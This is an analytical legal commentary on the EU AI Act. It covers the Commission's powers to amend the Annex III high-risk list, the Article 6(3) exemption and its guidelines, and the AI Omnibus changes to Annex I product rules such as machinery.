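The article does not weight these factors or specify which listed use is the benchmark. A new use might be as risky as software that detects cheating in tests but much less risky than software that predicts who will commit a crime. If a new use only has to match the least dangerous entry, the European Commission can add many uses. In its first yearly review of the list, *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the Commission asks for "a demonstrable and comparable risk" and claims some discretion in applying the criteria,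 but it does not choose a benchmark.

The Commission can remove a use from the list only if it no longer poses "any significant risks" and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection under EU law. The words "no longer" fit a use that has become safer, but they less clearly fit one that never belonged on the list. It is also unclear which test applies if the Commission wants to narrow an entry, for example by giving insurers the same fraud exception as banks. That would modify the entry, but it would also remove some systems from the list.

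There is some doubt about when the Commission may first use these powers. Article 97, as restated in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), confers them for five years from 1 August 2024. But the institute's copy of Article 7 lists that article's start date as 2 December 2027, the same as for the rest of the Annex III rules. If that date applies, the Commission would have 20 months to use the powers before they first come up for renewal.

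### A worked example: software that screens tenants

Respondents to the Commission's 2025 consultation said that Annex III does not clearly cover tenant screening software, which scores people who apply to rent a home.

The entry would have to fit area 5, access to essential services. Most landlords are private, so the Commission would need to show that renting a home is an essential private service. The recital on credit scoring supports this, because it lists housing among the essential services that a person's score can affect.

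Credit scoring is the obvious comparison for tenant-screening software, since both draw on financial records and can reproduce old patterns of discrimination. An applicant in a city with few vacant flats can hardly opt out of screening and has much less power than the landlord. A rejected applicant cannot easily get the flat once someone else has moved in, and in any case Article 7 forbids the Commission to treat harm to fundamental rights as easily reversible. In deciding whether to list tenant screening, the Commission would have to weigh these concerns against the benefits, such as faster decisions and fewer unpaid rents, and against the protection tenants already have under data protection and anti-discrimination law.

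The facts would be harder to establish than the law. The Commission would have to find out how many landlords use tenant-screening software, whether they check its scores, and what harm applicants have suffered. If agents use it only to put applications in order, the risk may well be lower than in credit scoring. If two or three companies screen most applicants in a city, one biased model could keep the same people out of many of the city's rental homes, and the case for adding this use to Annex III would be strong.

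The drafters would also have to account for overlap with existing entries. A tool that predicts whether someone can afford the rent may already count as evaluating creditworthiness, but one that searches for past disputes with neighbours probably does not.

### Why a new area needs a new law

Chatbots that offer emotional support are hard to place on the list. One government and several respondents to the consultation asked whether they should be classified as high-risk. Some count as medical devices, and some are already on the list because they recognise emotions. The Commission found that most of the others match no listed use. They don't fit easily into one of the list's areas either, unless conversation with a chatbot counts as an essential service. If they fit no area, the Commission cannot add them by delegated act, even if they are dangerous.

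Parliament's 2023 position would have let the Commission add areas as well as uses if the risk was high enough. The final law gives the Commission power over uses alone, so Parliament and Council must amend the law to create or widen an area. The ruling in Austria's case suggests that they could have delegated this larger political choice to the Commission.

By contrast, the Commission could try to restore recommender systems by delegated act, even though the legislators dropped them, because Parliament had placed them in area 8, with elections. Opponents would argue that Parliament and Council had already decided the matter. Austria made a similar argument about nuclear power and lost, but the Taxonomy Regulation had left that question open.

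*Article 112*, on the European Commission's online guide to the Act, sets two timetables for reviews. Each year the Commission must assess whether the listed uses and the banned practices need amending, and report to Parliament and Council. Its report on the area headings is due by 2 August 2028, and then every four years. The Commission may propose a new law sooner if necessary. The Act took just over three years from proposal to signature, and the AI Omnibus took less than eight months.

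### The first yearly review

The Commission sent its first review to Parliament and Council on 20 May 2026 and proposed no change to Annex III. It has not used its power to amend the list, and the AI Omnibus, which followed in July, changed neither the annex nor Article 7.

During the review, many governments said at meetings of the AI Board, which brings together national representatives, that they saw no need to change the list, and seven confirmed this in writing. Most thought it was too early for changes because the high-risk rules did not yet apply. A public consultation from 6 June to 18 July 2025 received 547 responses, about a fifth of which suggested new uses, wider entries or new areas. The Commission reported that a "substantial number" considered the list adequate, but that group included everyone who had skipped the question. The figures therefore show limited demand for change,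 but not how many people support the present list.

Officials also examined 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, taken from an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) database based mainly on news reports. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, and about 30 per cent deserved a closer look. A third of those, roughly 380, concerned the areas listed in Annex III.

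Some of the Commission's decisions show how it applies the comparison in Article 7. Cameras that detect traffic offences fall under law enforcement, but the Commission judged them less risky than the listed police uses because they usually lead to administrative penalties. It found little evidence of serious harm from AI for independent study. It reached a similar view of AI that helps authorities decide on driving or firearms licences, but will keep monitoring that use. It will also monitor tenant screening, debt collection, motor and home insurance, and AI that keeps infrastructure running without being a safety component. Many incidents involved political disinformation, which falls under area 8 but does not clearly match the entry on elections.

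The Commission excluded incidents it considered hypothetical and looked only at damage that had occurred or was reasonably likely. Article 7 is broader because it also counts "significant concerns" about harm and the potential extent of that harm. Relying on news of past incidents works better for chatbots than for software that screens tenants, because rejected applicants may never learn that a program scored them.

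The next yearly review is due in 2026. By October the published text of Annex III still had the same entries as in 2024.

### Are fixed lists a good way to regulate AI?

The main criticism of a list is that it has gaps. Smith (2026), in *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, argues that therapy chatbots are the problem the Commission could not classify, and attributes documented deaths in Europe to them. A general rule for any AI that poses a serious risk to health would cover these chatbots immediately, but such open-ended tests create uncertainty.

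The boundaries of a list can also look arbitrary. An insurer that uses AI to price a health policy must meet the high-risk requirements, but one that uses it to price disability cover may not have to, even if it uses similar medical data. The Council's negotiations explain the difference better than any comparison of the risks does. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, by contrast, criticises the regime for overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems, and calls the changes in the AI Omnibus "more cosmetic than real". Adding more uses to the list would address Smith's objection but subject more systems to requirements that Raposo considers excessive.

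Updates are slow partly because regulators learn less about uses that are not on the list. Providers are required to report serious incidents only for high-risk systems. For unlisted uses, the Commission depends on complaints, journalists and researchers for the evidence of harm it wants before adding a use. Governments and the Commission also want to see how the current list works before changing it, and the AI Omnibus has delayed that.

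Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, notes that the Commission can update the annexes over time, but not the list of banned practices. Yet the list of bans is the one that has changed so far. The first review found that the bans did not cover AI that generates sexual images of children or of people who have not consented. Parliament and Council banned such systems two months later in the AI Omnibus, which they were already negotiating, so political will mattered more than the ease of the procedure.

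Predictability is the best argument for a list. A start-up that builds recruitment software can see from the annex that it will probably face the high-risk requirements, and plan for the cost before it writes any code. A person who thinks the software has treated them unfairly can check the same entry. Without a list, both would have to wait for an authority to assess the product.

A list also makes it harder for a company to negotiate its own classification. Because the entry is fixed, the company has to seek a change for the whole category, and rivals and critics can see the result. The insurers did exert pressure, but the text was public, and the entry that remained applies to all of them. The exemption in Article 6(3) reduces this advantage because it makes classification depend partly on the individual system's risk.

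Annex III leaves a gap for chatbots more because its areas are fixed than because it uses a list. The Commission could fill many gaps within an existing area by delegated act if it gathered the evidence, but it cannot use one to add a new area. New kinds of product are most likely to appear outside the areas that the drafters foresaw between 2021 and 2024.

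## The exemption for listed AI systems that pose no significant risk

A program that converts CVs into a standard format can do far less harm than one that chooses who gets an interview, but both may count as recruitment software under Annex III. Article 6(3) of the AI Act allows for this difference by exempting some listed systems from high-risk status. The provider decides whether its own system qualifies. The exemption can therefore remove systems from the high-risk tier in all eight of the annex's areas without any change to the list.

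### How an automatic list acquired an exception

In the Commission's 2021 proposal, every system with a listed use was high-risk. The Council and Parliament each added an exemption. *AI Act Synopsis* (Smiljanic and Block, 2023) compares these three versions. The last row of the table adds the final law.

| Version | When a listed system is not high-risk | Who decides | How the Commission clarifies the test |
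|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | Never | Nobody needs to | Not needed |
| Council, 2022 | Its output is "purely accessory" to a decision and so unlikely to cause significant risk | The provider | Implementing acts |
| Parliament, 2023 | It poses no significant risk of harm | The provider, which must notify an authority | Guidelines |
| Law, 2024 | It meets one of four conditions and does not profile people | The provider, which must document its assessment and register the system | Guidelines, plus delegated acts that can change the conditions |

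The Council's test concerned a system's role in a decision, while Parliament's concerned the harm the system could do. A system that took a trivial decision by itself would not have been exempt under the Council's test but could have been under Parliament's. Parliament's text also gave the authority three months to tell a provider that its classification was wrong. If the authority did not respond, the provider's classification stood.

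The Council wanted the Commission to define "purely accessory" in binding implementing acts, while Parliament preferred guidelines.

In September 2023, 118 organisations asked the legislators to restore the automatic list. Their statement, Amnesty International's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023), blames lobbying by "Big Tech and other industry players" for the change. The signatories mainly objected that companies would decide for themselves whether the law applied to them. They also predicted that member states would interpret the test differently, that authorities would lack the staff to check companies' assessments, and that careful developers would lose out to unscrupulous ones.

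The main objection applies more to the Council's version than to Parliament's, which at least involved an authority from the start. An automatic list also had a drawback, because it would have imposed the same duties on a harmless filing tool as on software that rejects job applicants.

On 25 September 2023 the Council's presidency put a compromise to national governments in *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023). Listed systems would be high-risk by default, but a provider could exempt a system that met one of three criteria if it documented its reasoning and registered the system. Authorities could carry out random checks. The remaining disagreement was over the criteria, which Parliament wanted to loosen to give providers more freedom. For many of the entries in Annex III, by contrast, Parliament had asked for more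 listed uses and fewer exceptions.

The negotiators met on 2 and 3 October but failed to agree, according to the presidency's next note, also titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Ten days later, Parliament's Legal Service produced a paper on the exemption, and the press described the paper as a legal opinion. Schmalenberger asked Parliament for a copy and reports the reply in *The EU Parliament’s legal office opinion on high-risk classification ‘filters’* (2023). Parliament said the service had issued no formal opinion, only an informal "non-paper" on Articles 6 and 7 and Annex III.

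The criticism from Parliament's lawyers changed little. Digital Watch's *EU’s AI Act* reports that Parliament's lead negotiators revised the text but kept most of the exemption. Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) notes that all three institutions agreed on the wording of Article 6 at their meeting in late October.

### The four conditions

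The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the final article. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes having no material influence on the outcome of a decision. This applies if the provider intends the system to do at least one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents;
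- improve the result of something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a drafted text;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or searching files.

The exemption covers only Annex III. AI that is high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I cannot use it.

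In its draft guidelines, the European Commission considers that the four conditions replace any separate assessment of risk. A provider whose system meets one of them does not also have to prove that the system is safe, and a provider whose system meets none cannot use the exemption, even if the system is harmless. For example, software that reads an applicant's CV and suggests interview questions might do little damage, but it may not meet any of the conditions because it analyses each application before anyone has assessed it.

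Risk still matters indirectly, because the Commission wants authorities to interpret the conditions narrowly and to ask whether a system influences decisions. The draft's examples show where it would draw the line:

| Condition | Exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" |
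| Improving finished work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones | Working out criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparatory task | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending how to decide the case |

For the second row, the Commission's view is that an improvement should not alter anyone's rights or their legal or economic position. But if software flags a contradiction in a refusal of benefits, the official may reverse the refusal, which changes the applicant's position a great deal. The exemption presumably still applies because a person made the change. If so, the test depends on who acts on the software's output as well as on the effect.

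### Profiling closes the exemption

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions for exemption. The AI Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, economic situation, health or reliability. AI processing is always automated, so a provider only has to check whether its system uses personal data to evaluate someone.

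Merely sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling. The same is true of a customs system that estimates a shipment's risk from its route and description, because it evaluates goods. A system that scores individual borrowers evaluates their economic situation, so a lender's scoring tool will rarely qualify for the exemption. Systems covered by the Annex III entry for profiling by the police can never qualify, because profiling is the listed use. In practice, the exemption mainly covers tools that handle documents or check procedures around a decision.

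### A recruitment tool in three versions

Annex III lists AI for recruitment, including software that analyses and filters job applications. Suppose a company sells three tools that all fall within that entry.

| What the tool does | Relevant condition | Does it profile anyone? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converts CVs into one format | Narrow procedural task | No, if it changes only the format | No |
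| Flags hiring decisions that depart from past practice | Detecting patterns | It depends whether it evaluates applicants or recruiters | Only if it profiles someone or escapes proper human review |
| Ranks applicants by suitability | None | Yes | Yes |

The CV converter stays exempt as long as it does not rate skills, hide CVs or suggest whom to interview. A good candidate could still miss an interview if the converter misreads an unusual layout and drops a qualification. The four conditions concern what the provider intends the tool to do, so the high-risk rules do not require an exempt tool to reach any particular level of accuracy.

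The company might also argue that Annex III does not list this use at all, because changing a file's format is not analysing or filtering applications. It would then be free of the high-risk requirements, as it would be under the exemption, but it would not have to document or register anything.

The consistency checker must compare decisions only after recruiters have finished their assessments. It may flag a rejected candidate whose qualifications resembled those of people the employer had hired, and show the evidence for the comparison. A person must then properly review the case, considering the original evidence as well as the flag.

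Profiling is the harder problem for this tool. The Commission's draft gives the example of software that looks for departures from earlier hiring decisions while evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics. The Commission considers this profiling of the recruiters, so the software is high-risk. Yet a recital of the AI Act gives software that finds anomalies in a teacher's grading as an example of what the exemption should cover. That software also evaluates someone's performance at work, which is one of the aspects named in the definition of profiling.

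The draft's example about benefit checks avoids the conflict by specifying that the tool does not evaluate staff. On that approach, an employer can probably use an exempt tool to check whether its decisions are consistent, but not to identify which recruiter is inconsistent, even though that may be more useful to an employer trying to stop discrimination.

The ranking tool does not qualify for the exemption, for two reasons. First, assigning a score or rank involves a value judgement, so the task is neither purely procedural nor merely preparatory. Second, predicting how suitable a person is for a job is profiling. Requiring a human to make the final choice would not make the tool exempt. The Commission considers that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, and that the law requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway.

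### Who checks the provider's assessment

Before selling an exempt system, the provider must write an assessment explaining why the system qualifies. According to the European Commission, the assessment should describe the system's purpose, identify the Annex III entry that covers it and the exemption condition it meets, and explain why it does not profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to authorities on request.

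If the provider is right, the duties in the Act's high-risk chapter do not apply to its customers either. For example, an employer using the consistency checker would not have to follow the rules for users of high-risk systems. The draft encourages buyers to check a claimed exemption in the database.

No authority has to approve the classification. Authorities can examine a system afterwards, require the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid those rules. Providers have less reason to wait than under Parliament's version, in which a three-month period ran from the date of notification. Most of the work also falls on authorities, which must choose which of many exempt systems to investigate.

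The AI Omnibus partly addresses the 2023 warning about different interpretations across the Union. It gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive power, with some exceptions, to supervise AI systems when the same company group develops both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. National authorities remain responsible for most other systems, including those that a small recruitment firm builds on another company's model.

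### The dispute over registration

The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the AI Omnibus would have abolished registration for exempt systems, though providers would still have had to document their assessments. The legislators kept registration but reduced the information it requires. Recital 22 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" and says that shortening the entries under Annex VIII would strike a better balance.

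Abolishing the registration requirement would have removed a check on whether a provider was right to judge its system's risk insignificant, because the provider would no longer have had to tell anyone about that judgement. The case for abolition was that a system without significant risk should not carry a burden designed for risky ones, but at the time of registration only the provider has judged that the risk is insignificant.

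Documentation alone does little to help an authority find a wrongly classified system, because the authority must know that the system exists before it can request the company's assessment. The database gives authorities a list to choose from and lets journalists, researchers and competitors report doubtful entries. Registrations for police, migration and border systems go into a section that the public cannot see, so they mostly help the authorities.

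The compromise looks reasonable, since filling in a form costs a company much less than meeting the high-risk requirements. Its value depends on what information the form still requires. If a company must identify the condition it relies on, outsiders can compare that claim with its advertising, which they could not do with only a name and address. The Annex III rules apply only from 2 December 2027, so there is no record yet of how often companies use or misuse the exemption.

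### The Commission's draft guidelines

Parliament and the Council gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The Commission missed the deadline. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission’s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that a week earlier a senior Commission official, Renate Nikolay, had stressed the need for legal certainty. Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026) reports that businesses were meanwhile lobbying for a pause in the high-risk rules.

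The European Commission published the draft on 19 May in three parts, on general principles, Annex I and Annex III. The part on Annex III is almost 150 pages long, and about eight of those pages cover the exemption. Most of the rest goes through the listed uses one by one.

Whether an AI system is classified as high-risk depends on what its provider intends it to do. The European Commission proposes that if a provider presents a general-purpose AI assistant as suitable for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses should count as intended, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. A vague product description would therefore not be enough by itself to avoid high-risk status. Nor would excluding job screening in the terms of service be enough if the company's advertisements show the assistant screening applicants.

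The draft interprets intended purpose broadly. It uses foreseeability to help decide what a provider intended, although the AI Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The rule makes sense for a company that profits from a use it officially disclaims, but it is harder on a small developer whose general description failed to mention recruitment.

A customer can also take on the provider's obligations. An employer does so if it takes a writing assistant that was not high-risk and adapts it to rank applicants, because this changes the assistant's intended purpose.

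AI agents are systems that plan and carry out a series of actions, often by using other software. The Commission would assess linked components as a single system if together they materially influence an individual decision on a listed matter. For example, one agent might put CVs into a table, another might look up the applicants' published work, and a third might propose a shortlist. The first might be exempt if sold separately, but not as part of this system.

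Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines* explains that the rule is meant to stop companies from designing systems to avoid the requirements. Freshfields, another law firm, says the remaining exception keeps a component outside the tier only if it is genuinely separable, performs a strictly procedural or preparatory function and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

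The draft is less consistent than these summaries suggest. In one passage, the exemption depends on whether the linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Another passage could deny the exemption to any component of a complex interconnected system, "such as agentic AI systems". On the second reading, an agent that only archives old applications would be high-risk because it belongs to such a system, even if nothing it does can affect a decision. The first reading fits the purpose of the exemption better.

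The Commission extended the consultation on its draft guidelines from 23 June to 23 July, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). *Artificial intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, warns that the exemption may be narrower than providers expect. *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, remarks that industry received the detailed guidance it had wanted just as the rules were delayed.

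A stricter reading raises costs for providers that had counted on the exemption, but it also addresses some of the fears that rights groups expressed in 2023. Under this reading, a company cannot claim the exemption merely by adding a human reviewer or dividing its product into modules. The groups' main objection is that providers decide for themselves whether they qualify, and only a new law could change that because the Act gives them the decision.

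The guidelines also do not oblige a provider to accept the Commission's interpretation. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, expects market surveillance authorities to start from that interpretation, so a provider that disagrees would need to be ready to explain why.

Secure Privacy also reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. It had not appeared by early December. If the Commission keeps its promise, providers will have about eleven months to classify their systems before the rules apply.

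### Changing the exemption by delegated act

Under Article 6(6), the Commission may also add to or modify the four conditions if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that some systems covered by Annex III pose no significant risk. Under Article 6(7), it must delete a condition if equally concrete and reliable evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain the Act's level of protection.

For example, the Commission could exempt the software that suggests interview questions only if it had evidence about such systems. An argument that the rules are expensive would not be enough. A trial might compare interviews with and without the software to check whether it steered recruiters towards harsher questions for some groups. Even good results might not justify a condition broad enough to cover every tool that makes suggestions about an individual.

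Articles 6(6) and 6(7) leave a gap when a condition exempts too many systems but is still useful. Article 6(7) only lets the Commission delete a condition. Article 6(6) lets it modify one, but requires evidence of harmless systems, which supports widening a condition, not narrowing it. The Commission might therefore find it easier to tighten a condition through its guidelines than through a delegated act.

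Article 6(8) adds further limits. A change must not reduce the overall level of protection, must take account of developments in technology and the market, and must be consistent with any additions to Annex III. The last requirement would make it difficult for the Commission to add tenant screening to the list and then exempt most tenant-screening software through a new condition.

Evidence for widening the exemption will probably be easier to get than evidence for deleting a condition. Companies that want a new exemption have reason to fund studies, but providers of exempt systems, like providers of unlisted systems, do not have to report serious incidents under the high-risk rules. The database could help the Commission decide which systems to study, which is another reason the dispute over registration mattered.

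The objection procedure would also favour a wider exemption once the Commission had adopted it, because opponents would need to assemble the majority to block it. Adding a condition could affect more systems than removing a single use from Annex III, because the condition would apply to every listed use that does not involve profiling.

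## Annex I: AI in machinery and other regulated products

Annex I starts from the law on the product that contains the AI, whereas Annex III classifies AI by what people use it for. The AI Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component, moved machinery from one part of Annex I to the other, and required the Commission to relax AI Act requirements where a product's own law protects people equally well. None of these changes was in the Commission's original proposal.

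### How AI in a product becomes high-risk

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk only if it is a product covered by one of the listed laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale. Software that detects tumours in scans can itself be a medical device, while a system that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger is a safety component of the lift.

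Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU accepts as evidence of compliance. The AI Omnibus confirms that manufacturers keep this option when a product contains high-risk AI, so an outside body might never examine the AI. To use the option, manufacturers must also follow harmonised standards, or Commission specifications, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

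### Section A and Section B

The two parts of Annex I have very different effects. Section A originally covered 12 kinds of product:

- machinery, lifts and cableways;
- toys, recreational boats and personal protective equipment;
- radio equipment, pressure equipment, gas appliances and equipment for explosive atmospheres;
- medical devices and in vitro diagnostic devices, such as blood tests.

The AI Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk AI in these products. The manufacturer follows the assessment procedure in the law covering the product and, as part of it, shows that the AI also meets the AI Act. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* calls this a combined conformity assessment.

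Section B originally covered transport, including cars, tractors, trains, aircraft and ships' equipment. AI in these products can still be high-risk, but almost none of the AI Act's duties apply to it directly. The other duties take effect only when the EU writes them into the law on each product. In aviation, for example, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adopts detailed safety rules. The AI Act sets no deadline for this, and the legislators expected it to happen only "in due course".

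### The new definition of a safety component

Under the AI Omnibus, a component still counts as a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure would be dangerous. But the Omnibus defined "safety function" and added three paragraphs to Article 6.

| Question | Original AI Act | After the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| When does a component fulfil a safety function? | No definition | When its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property |
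| Does a component count if its failure is dangerous? | Yes | Yes, and Article 6(1b) confirms this for dangers to health and safety |
| Does AI for convenience, automation or better performance count? | No specific rule | Not if it serves only non-safety purposes (Article 6(1a)), unless its failure would endanger health and safety |
| What if a product needs outside assessment only because it might cause radio interference? | Its AI could be high-risk | Its AI is not high-risk under Article 6(1), unless the interference affects health and safety (Article 6(1c)) |

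The *EU AI Act Update* (2026) by the law firm Orrick describes the definition as narrower. The added words mainly exclude systems that improve safety as a side effect. Suppose a factory uses software to predict when a machine's bearings will wear out, to avoid stoppages. The software may also detect wear that could injure someone. Under the original text, an authority could have argued that this was a safety function. Now the provider's intended purpose decides the question, and that purpose is to avoid stoppages.

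The software could still count under the failure test, because if the factory relied on it and stopped inspecting the bearings by hand, a missed warning could lead to an injury. Future disputes will probably be about how likely and how direct the danger must be. Parliament wanted to exclude convenience and performance functions if their failure "would not directly create risks". The final text omits the word "directly", so a failure that leads to harm through several steps may be enough.

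The rules are less clear about property. The definition still covers components whose failure endangers property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. A performance tool that could wreck a machine without hurting anyone fits the definition, yet Article 6(1a) may exclude it.

The new wording also affects Annex III, whose entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components. Article 6(1a) applies throughout the AI Act, so some systems in power or water networks may no longer be high-risk even though the text of Annex III has not changed.

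### Testing the definition on a robot arm

The table applies the definition to four AI systems that might be in a factory robot arm that lifts heavy parts while people work nearby.

| AI system | Is its purpose to prevent harm? | Could its failure hurt someone? | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision detection that stops the arm when a person comes close | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Energy optimiser that works within limits set by a separate safety controller | No | No, it would only waste electricity | No |
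| Energy optimiser that can cut power while the arm is holding a load | No | Yes, the load could fall | Yes, under Article 6(1b) |
| Camera that checks the colour of finished parts | No | No | No |

The two energy optimisers could run the same software, but they are classified differently because only one machine has an independent controller that blocks dangerous commands. A manufacturer can therefore keep an optimiser out of the high-risk tier by designing a safer machine, which is a useful incentive as long as the controller works. The rule is harder on a company that sells the optimiser separately, because the company may not know how customers will connect it.

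If machinery law did not require an outside assessment for this arm, even the collision detector would stay out of the tier.

### Machinery moves to Section B

The Machinery Directive of 2006 was the first entry in Section A until the AI Omnibus deleted it and added the Machinery Regulation of 2023 to Section B. The Regulation replaces the Directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks.

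A robot arm's collision detector can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but the manufacturer will find the detailed requirements in machinery law. The Commission must add them through delegated acts that amend Annex III of the Machinery Regulation (not Annex III of the AI Act). The new rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, training data and human oversight, as well as its rules on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The new rules must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own requirements start to apply to products in Section A.

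This arrangement is stronger than the one for aviation. For machinery, the Commission has a deadline and must ensure "a level of protection consistent with" the AI Act, whereas for aircraft it only has to take the Act's requirements into account.

The arrangement may still leave out some duties of the people who use the machines. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, an employer must assign competent people to oversee a high-risk system and inform workers before introducing it. That article no longer applies to AI in machinery, and the delegated acts do not have to reflect it. Machinery law mainly regulates manufacturers, so it is not an obvious place for such duties. Separate EU workplace safety laws still bind employers, but they were not written with AI in mind.

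### Article 2(13): relaxing requirements where laws overlap

The other 11 product laws stayed in Section A. The original AI Act already let manufacturers covered by these laws combine its testing and paperwork with the testing and paperwork product law required, but they had to meet every AI Act requirement. The new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit those requirements.

The Commission can limit an AI Act requirement only if the product's own law provides at least as much protection as that requirement and the limit does not reduce the overall level of protection under the AI Act. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that specify which systems and requirements are affected and how far each requirement is limited.

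If medical device law already requires makers of tumour-detection software to manage risks to patients, and those duties match the AI Act's duty to manage risk, the Commission could relax the AI Act's version. But the software might also miss more tumours in women because its training data came mostly from men. If medical device law did not require manufacturers to check for this, the Commission could not relax the AI Act's rules on training data just because medical device law is strict in other ways.

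The software would remain high-risk in either case. Article 2(13) changes what high-risk status requires without changing the list or the definition, so providers' duties could shrink while the number of high-risk systems stayed the same.

Parliament gained more control over this power during the negotiations. The Council's April draft would have used implementing acts, which Parliament cannot veto. The agreed text that the Council circulated in May provided for delegated acts instead, and so does the law. Some summaries, including Orrick's, still refer to implementing acts.

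### What the Commission, Parliament and Council wanted

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025 and stated in the explanatory memorandum that the amendments "do not affect the scope of the regulated AI systems". It planned to address the overlap between the AI Act and machinery law through guidelines. It described its amendments as technical and concluded that they did not need an impact assessment. The legislators therefore had no Commission assessment of how many systems would leave the high-risk tier when they later changed the scope.

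The Council adopted a position close to the proposal on 13 March 2026. Parliament went much further on 26 March, adopting its position by 569 votes to 45, according to Conventus Law. The amendments in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) would have moved all 12 product categories in Section A to Section B.

| Issue | Commission, November 2025 | Parliament, March 2026 | Council presidency, April 2026 | Law, July 2026 |
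|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product categories in Section A | 12 | None | 12, with moving machinery as a possible concession | 11 |
| Safety component in Article 6(1) | No change | Must be necessary for meeting EU safety requirements | Must be intended to reduce risks, or be dangerous if it fails | The same two tests, plus Article 6(1a) to (1c) |
| Overlapping requirements | Guidelines | Product law becomes the main framework | Implementing acts and guidelines | Delegated acts and guidelines |

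Parliament reasoned that applying both sets of rules could raise costs and create legal uncertainty without protecting people any better. Its text would have immediately treated the AI Act's technical requirements as part of each product law, rather than creating a simple exemption. The Commission could then have adapted those requirements to each sector, but could not have gone beyond the AI Act.

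The Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), an internal note of 17 April, records "no support" among the governments for moving every sector. The Council's Cypriot presidency warned that the move would leave the products "largely exempted" from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future and make the rules inconsistent across sectors.

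The warning about exemption was too strong, because Parliament would have written the technical requirements into product law. But Parliament's text did not carry over duties such as quality management and incident reporting. The final law includes those duties for machinery. It is still weaker than Parliament's version in one respect, because the technical requirements will not apply to machines until the Commission adopts a delegated act.

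The presidency offered a package that included a new definition of a safety component, intended "to clearly reduce the number of AI systems that are regulated as high-risk". It also asked governments whether they would go further if Parliament refused the package. The most far-reaching option was to move some product laws to Section B, and the note gave machinery as an example.

Talks on 28 April lasted 12 hours and broke down over Annex I at about two in the morning, as Bracy reports in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. All three institutions had already agreed to postpone the high-risk rules, but the postponement was part of the same law. Without a deal, the requirements for Annex III systems would have applied from 2 August. The negotiators reached agreement on 7 May after another nine hours of talks.

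### Why machinery moved and medical devices stayed

Germany's key demands included moving machinery, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. In April, German chancellor Friedrich Merz had told company leaders that he wanted to free industrial AI from a "regulatory straightjacket". The engineering company Siemens called for an end to "double regulation". Arba Kokalari, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, denied that the change was a concession to Germany alone, saying that many European companies had complained. She said that Parliament had wanted to move 12 laws but the Council had accepted only one.

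The European Union justifies the move in recital 42 of the AI Omnibus by citing the "specific nature" of machinery and the need for simpler rules, but it does not explain why this reasoning applies to a robot arm and not to a lift. A more practical reason may be that the Machinery Regulation is new and, as EUROGIP notes, already addresses software, autonomous systems and AI. The Commission can therefore add the AI Act's requirements to a law that regulates similar risks.

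This made machinery a convenient choice, but it does not show that the overlap was worse there than elsewhere. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry association, made much the same argument for medical devices. According to Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, it pointed out that small and medium-sized firms make up 95 per cent of Europe's medical technology companies and would still have overlapping duties under two laws. The association also regretted the outcome for "connectivity champions", presumably companies that make radio equipment.

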